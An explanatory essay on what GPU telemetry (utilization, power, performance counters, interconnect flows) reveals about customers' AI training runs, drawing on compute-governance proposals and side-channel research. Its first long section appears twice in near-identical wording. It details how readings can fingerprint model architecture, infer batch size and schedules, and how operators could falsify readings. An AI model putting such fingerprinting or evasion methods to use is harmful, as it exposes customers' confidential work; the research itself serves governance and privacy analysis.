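# What on-chip usage telemetry exposes about customers' AI workloads

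## What AI chips record about the work they run

AI accelerators are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that perform the parallel arithmetic used in artificial intelligence. Like most modern processors, they record their own activity, including how busy their arithmetic units are, how much memory is in use, how much power they draw and how much data they send to neighbouring chips. Engineers call these readings telemetry once the hardware or its software shares them with someone else. Data-centre staff use telemetry to find idle or faulty machines. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that chips also report some readings to a vendor, a cloud operator or a regulator, so that an outsider could check how a company has used its computing power. But a reading detailed enough to show that a company trained a model may also reveal something about the model.

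### How an accelerator runs a model

A large language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The length of this list is the model's width. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies it by large matrices. The entries of these matrices are the model's parameters, or weights, and training searches for good values for them. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer also lets a token use information from the tokens before it. A dense transformer uses all of its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of them.

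Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token at each position in a batch of text. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives how much, and in which direction, a small change to each parameter would change the prediction error. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. An optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust the parameters. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, needs only the forward pass.

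An AI workload runs on the chip as a succession of kernels, small programs that each do one part of the computation, such as a matrix multiplication. A kernel loads weights and intermediate results from the memory beside the processor, does its arithmetic and writes the result back. When engineers divide a model among many chips, kernels alternate with exchanges of data, typically over NVLink inside an NVIDIA server and over a network between servers. These phases leave different traces. Matrix multiplication keeps the tensor cores (the units that specialize in it) busy and the power draw high. The optimizer update in training mostly waits on memory, so the chip is less active. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this phase made training stand out more than any other phase did.

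In a hypothetical run of ordinary size, a company trains a dense transformer with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and about 70 billion 16-bit parameters on 1,024 GPUs. The weights alone take up 140 gigabytes, and training needs several times as much again for gradients and optimizer state, so the model has to be split across GPUs. The company splits each layer's matrices across 8 GPUs (tensor parallelism), assigns successive blocks of 20 layers to 4 such groups (pipeline parallelism), and runs 32 copies of this 32-GPU arrangement on different text (data parallelism). In every training step, the 8 tensor partners combine partial results inside each layer, each of the 4 pipeline stages passes its output to the next, and the 32 copies sum their gradients.

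An outsider who learned the depth and width of a standard transformer could estimate its parameter count to within about a tenth. Each layer has about 12 × width² parameters, so 80 layers of width 8,192 have 12 × 80 × 8,192², or roughly 64 billion. Vocabulary tables and variations in layer design account for the rest of the model's size.

### From slow readings to fine ones

Utilization readings are the slowest kind and the easiest to get. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation offers them through the NVML software library. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine: the percentages of time the processor and the memory were busy, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the connection to the host computer. They call these readings privacy-preserving because none contains code, weights or training data. That fairly describes what the readings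 contain, but it leaves open what somebody could infer from them.

Performance counters are hardware registers that each count one kind of event. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation for its data-centre monitoring software DCGM, they give the share of cycles in which the tensor cores and the units for 64-, 32- and 16-bit arithmetic were active, the share in which memory moved data, and the bytes that crossed NVLink and PCIe. Some newer chips report tensor-core activity separately for each number format, according to the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, so a recipient of the data could see which numeric precision a workload used. All of these figures are averages over an interval, so a tensor reading of 20 percent may mean that a fifth of the processors were fully active throughout, or that all of them were active for a fifth of the time.

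A kernel trace lists kernels in order, with their timing and sometimes their counter values. In the 70-billion-parameter run, a trace from one GPU would show roughly the same group of kernels 20 times in a forward pass, once for each layer in that GPU's pipeline stage. Memory-access records are more detailed and include the addresses that each kernel reads and writes. NVIDIA's counters measure how busy the memory was, but not which addresses the traffic went to.

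Interconnect flows record which chip sent how much data to which other chip, and when. The counters on a single GPU give only total bytes, not which chip was at the other end. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe that no single device can map the whole network, because a server's main processor has access only to its own network interfaces and a switch only to the devices plugged into it. However, cluster-management software already gives operators much of this information in one place.

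| Kind of telemetry | Usual rate | Cost to the workload | Who can read it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization readings | Once a second | None that Rahman and Tajdari could measure | Software on the host machine, without special set-up |
| Performance counters | Once a second by default, ten times a second at most | "Low", according to NVIDIA | Administrators, and others if administrators allow it |
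| Kernel traces | One entry per kernel | 1,200–5,300% extra running time with counters for every kernel, as Rahman and Tajdari report | As for performance counters |
| Memory-access records | One entry per access | Depends on the method | Whoever can instrument the program or the hardware |
| Interconnect flows | Byte totals at the rate of the counters; flow logs at the operator's choice | Depends on where the operator collects them | The cluster's operator |

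An overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 percent means that a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. The figure comes from earlier work that used Nsight Compute, a debugging tool, to read counters kernel by kernel. Recording only kernel names and start times adds much less overhead, but the full version is too slow to leave on through weeks of training. The most detailed records are also too large to store in full. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider network taps, devices that would copy the traffic between chips or servers, and calculate that a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. Any such scheme would have to sample the data or process it on the spot. They regard a tap between a chip and its own memory as very difficult to build, because manufacturers package the two together and the connection carries terabytes a second.

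Access to the counters isn't always limited to administrators. *How To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non Admin Users*, a support page from the cloud company Crusoe, shows customers how to unlock them on an H100. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* explains how to display them in Run:ai, its platform for managing clusters.

Recipients also differ in what they already know, which matters as much as the readings. The same power curve could be close to meaningless for one recipient and quite informative for another. A cloud operator knows how many GPUs a customer has rented and how the network connects them. The chip vendor doesn't know this unless someone sends it data, as owners who install NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence agent do, but it knows better than anyone how its software libraries behave on its chips. A regulator may have the customer's declarations to compare with the readings.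 A foreign government might obtain telemetry by compelling a vendor in its jurisdiction to provide it, or by stealing it from any of the other recipients.

### What governance proposals would have chips log

O'Gara and colleagues define hardware-enabled mechanisms as functions built into AI hardware that serve policy goals such as transparency or non-proliferation. They argue for working through hardware because data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that a handful of companies make. High-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them would not affect most computing. Baker and colleagues add that rival states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot check that others do the same. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, bases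 its case on export controls. American officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country, so the controls restrict harmless and harmful buyers alike. Chips that could prove their location might allow narrower rules.

The purposes require very different amounts of information, and verifying location requires the least. A chip returns a signed reply to a server at a known place, and the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The chip doesn't have to send any information about the workload.

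Training thresholds need a running total. Until its repeal in January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a chip could support such a rule by signing a count of the work it has done. O'Gara and colleagues cite a proposal to meter clock cycles alone, as a good enough stand-in for operations. The 70-billion-parameter run would be nowhere near that line. At two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, each token costs about 420 billion operations, and the company would have to train on some 240 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. (For the largest developers, O'Gara and colleagues give a figure of more than 100,000 H100 GPUs.)

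Telemetry starts to conflict with customers' secrecy when it is used to identify the type of workload. O'Gara and colleagues suggest distinguishing frontier training from other computing by the number of accelerators, steady use near peak capacity, and the communication patterns that go with different forms of parallelization. Those patterns reveal the customer's parallelism layout. More detailed schemes would collect more. In one design that Baker and colleagues describe, chips would log traces of their activity so that a verifier could test declared models, data and code. They want the analysis done under technical confidentiality protections, in some versions on the chip itself, so that only the result is released.

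All of these purposes need readings that the verifier can trust, which today's chips don't provide. The operator controls the software that reads NVML and so could report values without measuring them, as Gargiulo and Kulp warn. Users can also reset performance counters. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) start from the lack of trusted telemetry and test measurements that don't use the vendor's counters. O'Gara and colleagues instead propose that manufacturers build secure meters, which would count much the same events but which the user could not reset, and that the chip sign the results. The customer could then no longer withhold or edit a reading it considered too revealing.

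Proponents of monitoring acknowledge that it could leak data and that the chips may not be secure enough. O'Gara and colleagues accept that data shared with a government agency might leak, that leaks could pass one developer's breakthroughs to its competitors, and that spies would target a monitoring agency. They cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s telephone-encryption chip with a back door for the US government, which was never widely used. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips would withstand a determined state, and they estimate that replacing 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. I think weak security is, if anything, the more awkward problem for customers, because a poorly protected log could be stolen as well as falsified.

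## What AI chips record about the work they run

AI accelerators are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that perform the parallel arithmetic artificial intelligence requires. Like most modern processors, they record how busy their arithmetic units are, how much memory is in use, how much power they draw and how many bytes they send to neighbouring chips. Engineers call these readings telemetry once the hardware or its software makes them available to others. Data-centre staff use telemetry to find idle or faulty machines. Researchers in AI governance have also proposed that chips report some readings to a vendor, a cloud operator or a regulator, so that an outsider could check what a company has done with its computing power. But readings detailed enough to show that a company trained a model may also reveal something about the model.

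### How an accelerator runs a model

A large language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies it by large matrices. The entries of these matrices are the model's parameters, or weights, and training searches for good values for them. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer also lets a token use information from the tokens before it. A dense transformer uses all of its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them for each token.

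Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token at each position in a batch of text. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how much, and in which direction, a small change to each parameter would alter the prediction error. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Finally, an optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the parameters. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, needs only the forward pass.

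The chip runs all of this as a series of kernels, small programs that each do one part of the computation, such as a matrix multiplication. A kernel loads weights and intermediate results from the memory beside the processor, does its arithmetic and writes the result back. When engineers divide a model among many chips, kernels alternate with exchanges of data, typically over NVLink inside an NVIDIA server and over a network between servers. Different phases of the work leave different traces. Matrix multiplication keeps the tensor cores (the units that specialize in it) busy and the power draw high. The optimizer update mostly waits on memory, so the chip is less active. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this made training easier to recognize than any other phase did.

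In a hypothetical training run of ordinary size, a company trains a dense transformer with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and about 70 billion 16-bit parameters on 1,024 GPUs. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, and training needs several times that much additional memory for gradients and the optimizer's records, which is more than a single GPU can hold. The company splits each layer's matrices across 8 GPUs (tensor parallelism), assigns successive blocks of 20 layers to 4 such groups (pipeline parallelism), and runs 32 copies of this 32-GPU arrangement on different text (data parallelism). In every step, the 8 GPUs in each tensor-parallel group combine partial results inside each layer, the 4 pipeline stages pass their output along, and the 32 copies sum their gradients.

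An outsider who learned the depth and width of such a model could estimate its parameter count to within about a tenth. A standard transformer layer has about 12 × width² parameters, so 80 layers of width 8,192 have 12 × 80 × 8,192², or roughly 64 billion. Vocabulary tables and variations in layer design account for the rest of the model's size.

### From slow readings to fine ones

Utilization readings are the slowest kind and the easiest to get. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation provides them through a software library called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine: the percentages of time the processor and the memory were busy, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the connection to the host computer. They call these readings privacy-preserving because none contains code, weights or training data. That fairly describes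 what the readings contain, but it leaves open what someone could infer from them.

Performance counters are hardware registers that each count one kind of event. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation for its data-centre monitoring software DCGM, they show the share of cycles in which the tensor cores and the 64-, 32- and 16-bit arithmetic units were active, the share in which memory moved data, and the bytes transferred over NVLink and PCIe. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* lists separate tensor-core activity figures for each number format on some newer chips, so a recipient could read the numeric precision directly. The activity figures are all averages over an interval. A tensor reading of 20 percent may mean that a fifth of the processors were fully active for the whole interval, or that all of them were active for a fifth of it.

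A kernel trace lists individual kernels in order, with the timing and sometimes the counter values for each. In the 70-billion-parameter run, a trace from one GPU would show nearly the same group of kernels 20 times in a forward pass, once for each layer in its pipeline stage. Memory-access records are more detailed and list the addresses that each kernel reads and writes. NVIDIA's counters measure how busy the memory was, but not which addresses were accessed.

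Interconnect flows record which chip sent how much data to which other chip, and when. The counters on a single GPU give only total bytes and don't identify the other chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that no single device has data on all the flows, because a server's main processor has access only to its own network interfaces and a switch only to the devices plugged into it. However, cluster-management software already gives operators much of this information in one place.

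| Kind of telemetry | Usual rate | Cost to the workload | Who can read it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization readings | Once a second | None that Rahman and Tajdari could measure | Software on the host machine, without special set-up |
| Performance counters | Once a second by default, ten times a second at most | "Low", according to NVIDIA | Administrators, and others if administrators allow it |
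| Kernel traces | One entry per kernel | 1,200–5,300% extra running time with counters for every kernel, as Rahman and Tajdari report | As for performance counters |
| Memory-access records | One entry per access | Depends on the method | Whoever can instrument the program or the hardware |
| Interconnect flows | Byte totals at the rate of the counters; flow logs at the operator's choice | Depends on where the operator collects them | The cluster's operator |

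An overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 percent means that a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. The figure comes from earlier work that read counters kernel by kernel through Nsight Compute, a debugging tool. Recording only kernel names and start times adds much less overhead, but reading the full counters is too slow to keep up through weeks of training. The most detailed records would also produce too much data to store in full. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider network taps, devices that would copy the traffic between chips or servers, and calculate that a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. Any such scheme would have to sample the data or process it on the spot. They think a tap between a chip and its own memory would be very difficult to build, because manufacturers package the two together and the connection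 carries terabytes a second.

Users who aren't administrators can be given access to the counters. Crusoe's *How To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non Admin Users*, a cloud company's support page, shows customers how to unlock them on an H100. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* explains how to display them in Run:ai, NVIDIA's platform for managing clusters.

Recipients also differ in what they already know, so the same power curve could be nearly meaningless to one and quite informative to another. This prior knowledge may matter as much as the readings. A cloud operator knows how many GPUs a customer has rented and how the network connects them. The chip vendor can't see this unless someone sends it data, as owners who install NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence agent do, but it knows better than anyone how its software libraries behave on its chips. A regulator may have the customer's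 declarations to compare with the readings. A foreign government might obtain telemetry by compelling a vendor in its jurisdiction to hand it over, or by stealing it from any of the other recipients.

### What governance proposals would have chips log

O'Gara and colleagues use the term hardware-enabled mechanisms for functions, embedded in AI hardware, that serve policy goals such as transparency or non-proliferation. They argue for working through hardware because data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects made by a handful of companies. High-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them would not affect most computing. Baker and colleagues add that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot check that others do the same. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024),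 from the Washington think tank CNAS, bases its case on export controls. American officials could not reliably tell who held a chip once it had left the country, so the controls applied to harmless and harmful buyers alike. Chips that could prove their location might permit narrower rules.

These purposes require very different amounts of information. Checking a chip's location requires the least, because the chip doesn't have to send any information about its workload. It sends a signed reply to a server at a known place, and the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

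Training thresholds need a running total. Until its repeal in January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a chip could support such a rule by signing a count of the work it has done. O'Gara and colleagues cite a proposal to meter clock cycles alone, as a good enough stand-in for operations. The 70-billion-parameter run would be nowhere near that line. At two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, each token costs about 420 billion operations, and the company would have to train on some 240 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. (For developers at the frontier, O'Gara and colleagues give a figure of more than 100,000 H100 GPUs.)

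Telemetry begins to conflict with customer secrecy when it is used to identify the type of workload. To distinguish frontier training from other computing, O'Gara and colleagues suggest looking at the number of accelerators, steady use near peak capacity, and the communication patterns associated with different forms of parallelization. But those patterns also reveal how the customer has parallelized its workload. More ambitious schemes need more detailed data. In one design that Baker and colleagues describe, chips would log traces of their activity so that a verifier could test declared models, data and code. They want technical safeguards to keep that analysis confidential so that only a result is released, and in some versions the analysis would run on the chip itself.

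A verifier also needs readings it can trust, and today's telemetry does not provide them. Because operators control the software that reads NVML, they could report values they never measured, as Gargiulo and Kulp warn. Users can also reset performance counters. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) start from the shortage of trusted telemetry and test measurements that do not use the vendor's counters. O'Gara and colleagues instead propose that manufacturers build secure meters, which would count much the same events but which users could not reset, and that the chip sign the results. With such meters, the customer could no longer withhold or edit a reading it considered too revealing.

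O'Gara and colleagues, who are proponents, accept that data shared with a government agency might leak, that leaks could pass one developer's breakthroughs to its competitors, and that a monitoring agency would become a target for attacks. They cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a back door for the US government that was never widely used. Baker and colleagues, also proponents, doubt that the security features in current AI chips are robust, and they put the cost of replacing 4 million GPUs at $120 billion. Weak security is arguably the bigger problem for customers, since a poorly protected log could be stolen as well as tampered with.

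### What customers would want to keep secret

Baker and colleagues describe model weights and algorithms as the core intellectual property of AI laboratories. Neither utilization readings nor performance counters contain weights. "Algorithms" is a broad word, though, and it covers several things on which telemetry might bear:

- the architecture, meaning the kinds of layers, their number and width, and whether the model is dense
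- the model's size, which largely sets what it costs to run and so hints at the developer's margins
- the parallelism layout, such as 8 by 4 by 32, which engineers may reach only after much trial and error
- numeric precision, because a developer who can train stably with 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones saves memory and time
- custom kernels, which programmers write by hand to get more out of a chip than the standard libraries do
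- the training schedule: batch size, length of the run, restarts, and the point at which pre-training gives way to later stages

How sensitive each item is depends on the customer. A company that publishes its weights has already revealed its model's architecture and size, but it may still want to keep its kernels and schedule secret. If a company publishes nothing, telemetry could expose everything on the list. A rival might learn most from the schedule, which could show when a new model is nearly ready.

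### Telemetry and side channels

Telemetry reaches its recipient with the customer's knowledge, whether the customer volunteers it or a contract or law requires it. A side channel is an observable effect of a computation, such as its timing or power draw, that somebody exploits without consent. Both may rely on the same physical effect. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and sampled it ten million times a second. NVML also reports the chip's power draw, updated some tens of times a second, along with several quantities the probe does not capture.

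Much of the evidence on leakage comes from research on attacks. Gargiulo and Kulp list studies that recovered network architectures and weights from physical side channels, and others that reconstructed users' text from the way a mixture-of-experts model routed its tokens. Attackers have only the signals that escape, often with noise. A recipient of telemetry could get the same signals clean, with a time stamp and the chip's identity attached, and so could extract at least as much. Attack research therefore indicates the minimum that a willing or compelled disclosure of those signals would reveal.

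A successful attack shows the minimum that telemetry exposes only when the measurements and workloads are similar. Results from a megahertz probe do not carry over to one reading a second, because each one-second average covers thousands of kernels. An attack that works on one GPU with a small public model may fail on a run across 1,024 GPUs, or it may get easier with 1,024 views of the same repeating step. Only an experiment would show which. Failed attacks do not limit what a recipient of the telemetry could learn, since the recipient may have months of records and knowledge of the cluster that no attacker had.

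NVIDIA has already restricted telemetry because of attack research. By default, ordinary users cannot read the performance counters on its GPUs, and NVIDIA's support page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* attributes this to the company's security notice about *Rendered Insecure*, a paper on side-channel attacks against GPUs. The block keeps the counters from other users of the same machine, but the administrator can still read them, and in a cloud data centre the administrator may well work for someone other than the customer.

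## What once-a-second utilization and power readings reveal

Slow telemetry is the kind a cloud operator is most likely to have already, and Rahman and Tajdari tested how well it identifies training. They recorded the nine NVML readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were something else, such as physics simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering or idling. The training jobs ranged from small image classifiers to language models of 70 billion parameters, on at most eight GPUs.

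They then cut each log into short windows and computed 166 statistics for each one, including averages, spreads and the strength of any regular rhythm in the power draw. From these, a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, predicted whether the GPU had been training a model. It was correct for 98.2 percent of 30-second windows and 98.15 percent of five-second windows, which hold only five values of each reading. They kept all windows from each run together, in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier could not score well just by recognizing a run it had already seen.

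About 3 percent of the windows from other work set off a false alarm. An operator watching thousands of inference jobs would get false alarms regularly, though averaging over hours of one job would presumably remove many of them. The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight types of GPU and tested it on ordinary workloads on the ninth, accuracy stayed above 99 percent in every test. Deliberately disguising a workload lowers accuracy, most of all when the classifier wasn't trained on that kind of disguise.

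The tests all ran on single servers and didn't include anything close to a 1,024-GPU run or a busy inference service with many simultaneous users. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain easy to recognize because of the traffic between GPUs, and they say their classifier already picks up NVLink traffic. However, none of the nine readings measures NVLink, so the classifier could only have detected that traffic indirectly, for instance through its effect on power or utilization.

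### Why training shows up in the power draw

The backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass because the GPU does two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. The first computes how the error depends on the weights, so the optimizer can adjust them. The second computes how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the GPU uses to calculate the previous layer's gradients. Training therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. Because arithmetic uses energy, Rahman and Tajdari estimate that training also uses three times as much energy for the same number of tokens.

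But a recipient who sees only power doesn't know how many tokens the GPU processed. A GPU running inference does about as much arithmetic as one running training if it processes three times as many tokens, and a fully loaded chip draws a lot of power either way. Rahman and Tajdari ran into this problem when they tested 286 configurations on an H100, nearly all of them inference. In 101 cases, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell inside the training range. By this measure, processing a long prompt with a language model looked almost exactly like training, but generating an answer token by token did not, because most of the time was spent waiting for memory.

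The order of events separates training from inference more reliably. A training job repeats the same forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update for days or weeks, while an inference service responds to user requests as they arrive. In the version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari would deploy, the stage that separates training from inference ignores absolute levels of power and memory and uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings. This makes the classifier harder to fool and lets it work on many types of GPU. But customers have some reason to hide that rhythm, because the length of a training step reflects the size of the model and the amount of text in each batch.

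### Whether content-agnostic readings are private

Rahman and Tajdari call their readings content-agnostic and conclude that a regulator can use them to learn whether a GPU is training a model without learning the customer's secrets. They count hyperparameters (settings such as the batch size or the number of layers) among those secrets, along with weights and training data. The claim seems right for weights and training data, since none of the fingerprinting work below recovered either from readings this coarse. It is much weaker for hyperparameters, because a recipient may be able to infer them from the readings.

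*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is the most relevant test on data-centre hardware. It used logs from a cluster of V100 GPUs at MIT, with seven readings of utilization, memory, temperature and power taken about nine times a second. From one minute of data, its best classifier was 93 percent accurate at identifying which of 26 known network designs was being trained. The classifier needed only 28 numbers per minute, which described how much each reading varied and how the readings moved together. Those numbers don't depend on the order of the samples. A recipient of once-a-second readings would have 60 samples a minute instead of about 540, but could still compute the same numbers less precisely. Once-a-second sampling may therefore offer less protection against this kind of classification than it appears to.

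The 93 percent figure may overstate the classifier's accuracy. Many jobs in the data ran on several GPUs at once, and Tang and colleagues don't say whether they kept readings from the same job in the same set when they split the data into training and test sets. If they did not, the classifier trained on near-copies of some test cases. Even so, the result is in tension with the privacy claim. Rahman and Tajdari cite the work as evidence that telemetry can separate machine learning from other computing, which considerably understates its findings.

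Power and temperature readings alone may be enough to identify a model's family and parts of its architecture. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded both from an A40, a data-centre GPU, seven times a second for two minutes while it ran inference. Among eight public language models, they identified the right family 89 percent of the time on average. With nine transformers of their own, they got the number of attention heads (parallel units that compare tokens within a layer) right every time and the number of layers right in 96 to 100 percent of cases.

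Those last figures came from a classifier choosing from a short list of designs it had already seen, for instance between 12, 24, 32 and 48 layers, so they were not measurements of an unknown model. It would have labeled an 80-layer model as one of the listed designs. The largest public models had about 3 billion parameters. NVIDIA still took the finding seriously, replying that telemetry should be disabled in more security-sensitive uses, such as confidential computing, and that it was cautiously weighing how much more to expose.

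Research on smaller devices has found similar results. *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*, by Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues, studied NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers that run AI outside data centres. Their classifier used only total memory, processor and GPU usage, and identified with 99 percent accuracy which of eight families an image-recognition model belonged to. Accuracy was 87 percent for models in those families that the classifier had not been trained on. Memory usage over time was almost as accurate on its own as all the readings combined.

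Much of this doesn't carry over to a data centre:

- Patwari and colleagues took a sample about every 1.6 milliseconds, some 600 times as often as once a second.
- A Jetson's processor and GPU share one memory, so the curve also traced the loading of images and weights. A data-centre GPU has its own memory, and training software usually reserves a large block of it early on and keeps it, which leaves a nearly flat line.
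- Only one model ran at a time. When an encryption program ran alongside, accuracy fell from 86 to 17 percent as that program's data grew from 10 to 100 megabytes. This is less of a comfort to customers who rent whole GPUs, since they have no neighbours to blur the readings.

The procedure does carry over. Anyone with the same hardware can run known models on it, label the traces and compare a customer's log with them. Cloud operators and chip vendors are better placed to do this than any attacker, because they own a lot of the hardware and know which software their customers tend to use.

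The privacy claim therefore fails for a customer who runs a well-known model and wants to keep its identity private. Whether it holds for an unpublished architecture is an open question. This type of classifier can only return an entry from its list, and the nearest entry might be a useful hint or simply wrong. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that vendors restrict power and temperature readings to administrators and leave utilization and memory readings open to everyone. That may not be the right division, because the memory curve revealed so much on the Jetson boards. It also doesn't protect the customer when the recipient of the telemetry is the administrator.

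### From memory and power to a batch size

A recipient can also calculate an upper limit on a model's size without a library of known models. Suppose each GPU in the 70-billion-parameter run reports 60 gigabytes of memory in use. The recipient has to assume how many bytes each parameter needs in training, and 16 is a reasonable guess for 16-bit weights and gradients with a common type of optimizer. The 1,024 GPUs together use about 61 terabytes, enough for 3.8 trillion parameters, which is far too loose a limit to be useful. But the run contains 32 copies of the model. If the recipient knows that each copy occupies 32 GPUs, perhaps from the traffic between them, the limit drops to 120 billion.

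That is still well above the true 70 billion, because intermediate results and reserved but empty space take up the rest of the memory. Some training software saves memory by dividing the optimizer's records among the copies, in which case the same readings would allow about 440 billion parameters. Memory in use gives only an upper limit on the parameter count, because a small model can fill a large GPU if the software reserves the space.

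Power readings show how long a training step takes. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update produces a brief, deep dip in a GPU's power draw, and in steady training the dip recurs once per step. If the dips in a log are four seconds apart, each step probably takes four seconds. Detecting a rhythm takes at least two samples per cycle, so a single GPU's once-a-second log cannot resolve any period under two seconds. Faster steps may even appear as slower ones. For example, a step of 1.25 seconds would appear in the log as a false rhythm of five seconds.

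The two-second limit may not protect a large run. All 1,024 GPUs go through each step together, but their readings may be taken at slightly different times. A recipient with accurate time stamps could combine the logs to get many samples per second of what is effectively one signal. This would work only if each reading measures power over a brief moment rather than averaging it over the whole second. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp tried it.

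With the step time, the recipient can estimate how much text the company puts into each batch. Each token again costs about 6 operations per parameter. If each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second (400 TFLOP/s), then

tokens per batch = GPUs × operations per second × step time ÷ (6 × parameters)

= 1,024 × (400 × 10¹²) × 4 ÷ (6 × 70 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 million.

None of the nine readings supplies the 400 TFLOP/s. As Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show, the same power trace fits very different amounts of computation, because the energy cost of an operation varies with the number format, the values multiplied and the chip's voltage. The recipient has to bring a figure from elsewhere, such as published results for similar models on the same chip. Several other assumptions enter the calculation too, and an error in any of them changes the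 answer:

| The recipient assumes | Suppose that in fact | True batch, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 400 TFLOP/s per GPU | each GPU sustains 300 | 2.9 million |
| 70 billion parameters | the model has 120 billion, the ceiling from memory | 2.3 million |
| a dense model | a mixture-of-experts model uses 7 of its 70 billion parameters for each token | 39 million |
| 6 operations per parameter per token | the software repeats the forward pass to save memory, making it 8 | 2.9 million |
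| one run on 1,024 GPUs | two separate runs use 512 each | 2.0 million each |
| one dip per step | each step causes two dips | 7.8 million |

The batch-size estimate is least reliable for mixture-of-experts models. Memory holds all of a model's parameters, while the arithmetic involves only those used for a given token, and none of the nine readings directly separates the two. For a dense model, the estimate is better than the table might suggest. Developers often choose batch sizes that are powers of two, so an estimate within about 30 percent of the truth would be enough to single out 2²², or 4.2 million tokens.

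On the evidence here, this leak is possible but has not been demonstrated. Rahman and Tajdari used the periodicity of power as an input to their classifier but did not try to recover step times or batch sizes from it.

Estimating the total amount of training text takes fewer assumptions than estimating the batch size, because the total doesn't depend on the step time. If the run lasts 30 days at the same rate, the company trains on about 2.5 trillion tokens. Working out the schedule takes almost no assumptions. Utilization and power show directly when a job starts, how often it stalls and restarts, and when it ends, even if the throughput is uncertain. For a company about to release a model, those dates could matter more than the batch size.

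### Timing probes and current probes

Outsiders can also learn about a workload without the chip's own readings. Monfared and colleagues send a GPU small computing tasks and time the replies, which take longer when the customer's workload competes for the same parts of the chip. On a T4, an older data-centre GPU, replies took longer when the GPU was also running a language model of 7 billion parameters than when it was running one of 1.1 billion. Tasks made of long chains of arithmetic on large whole numbers slow down when the workload occupies the GPU's ordinary cores, while matrix multiplications slow down when it occupies the tensor cores. By comparing the delays, an outsider could tell which kind of core a workload relies on and roughly how heavy it is.

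Another of their tests measures memory. The outsider places a 60-gigabyte block of random data on an H100 and later, at an unpredictable moment, requests a calculation that has to read it. If the block is still in the GPU's memory, the reply is quick. If the software has moved it to the host computer, the reply takes over 350 milliseconds longer. A 72-billion-parameter model didn't fit beside the block and pushed part of it out, causing an obvious delay. The test gives a crude version of the memory-in-use reading without relying on anyone's software to report it. It hardly slows the customer's work, but the block takes up most of the GPU's memory.

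Monfared and colleagues tested these probes only on inference and give no error rates, so it isn't clear whether the probes could recognize training. The probes probably reveal less about a customer than NVML does, because each reply yields only one delay. They still show whether a model is large or small, and the designers list privacy leakage among the problems any future protocol would have to address.

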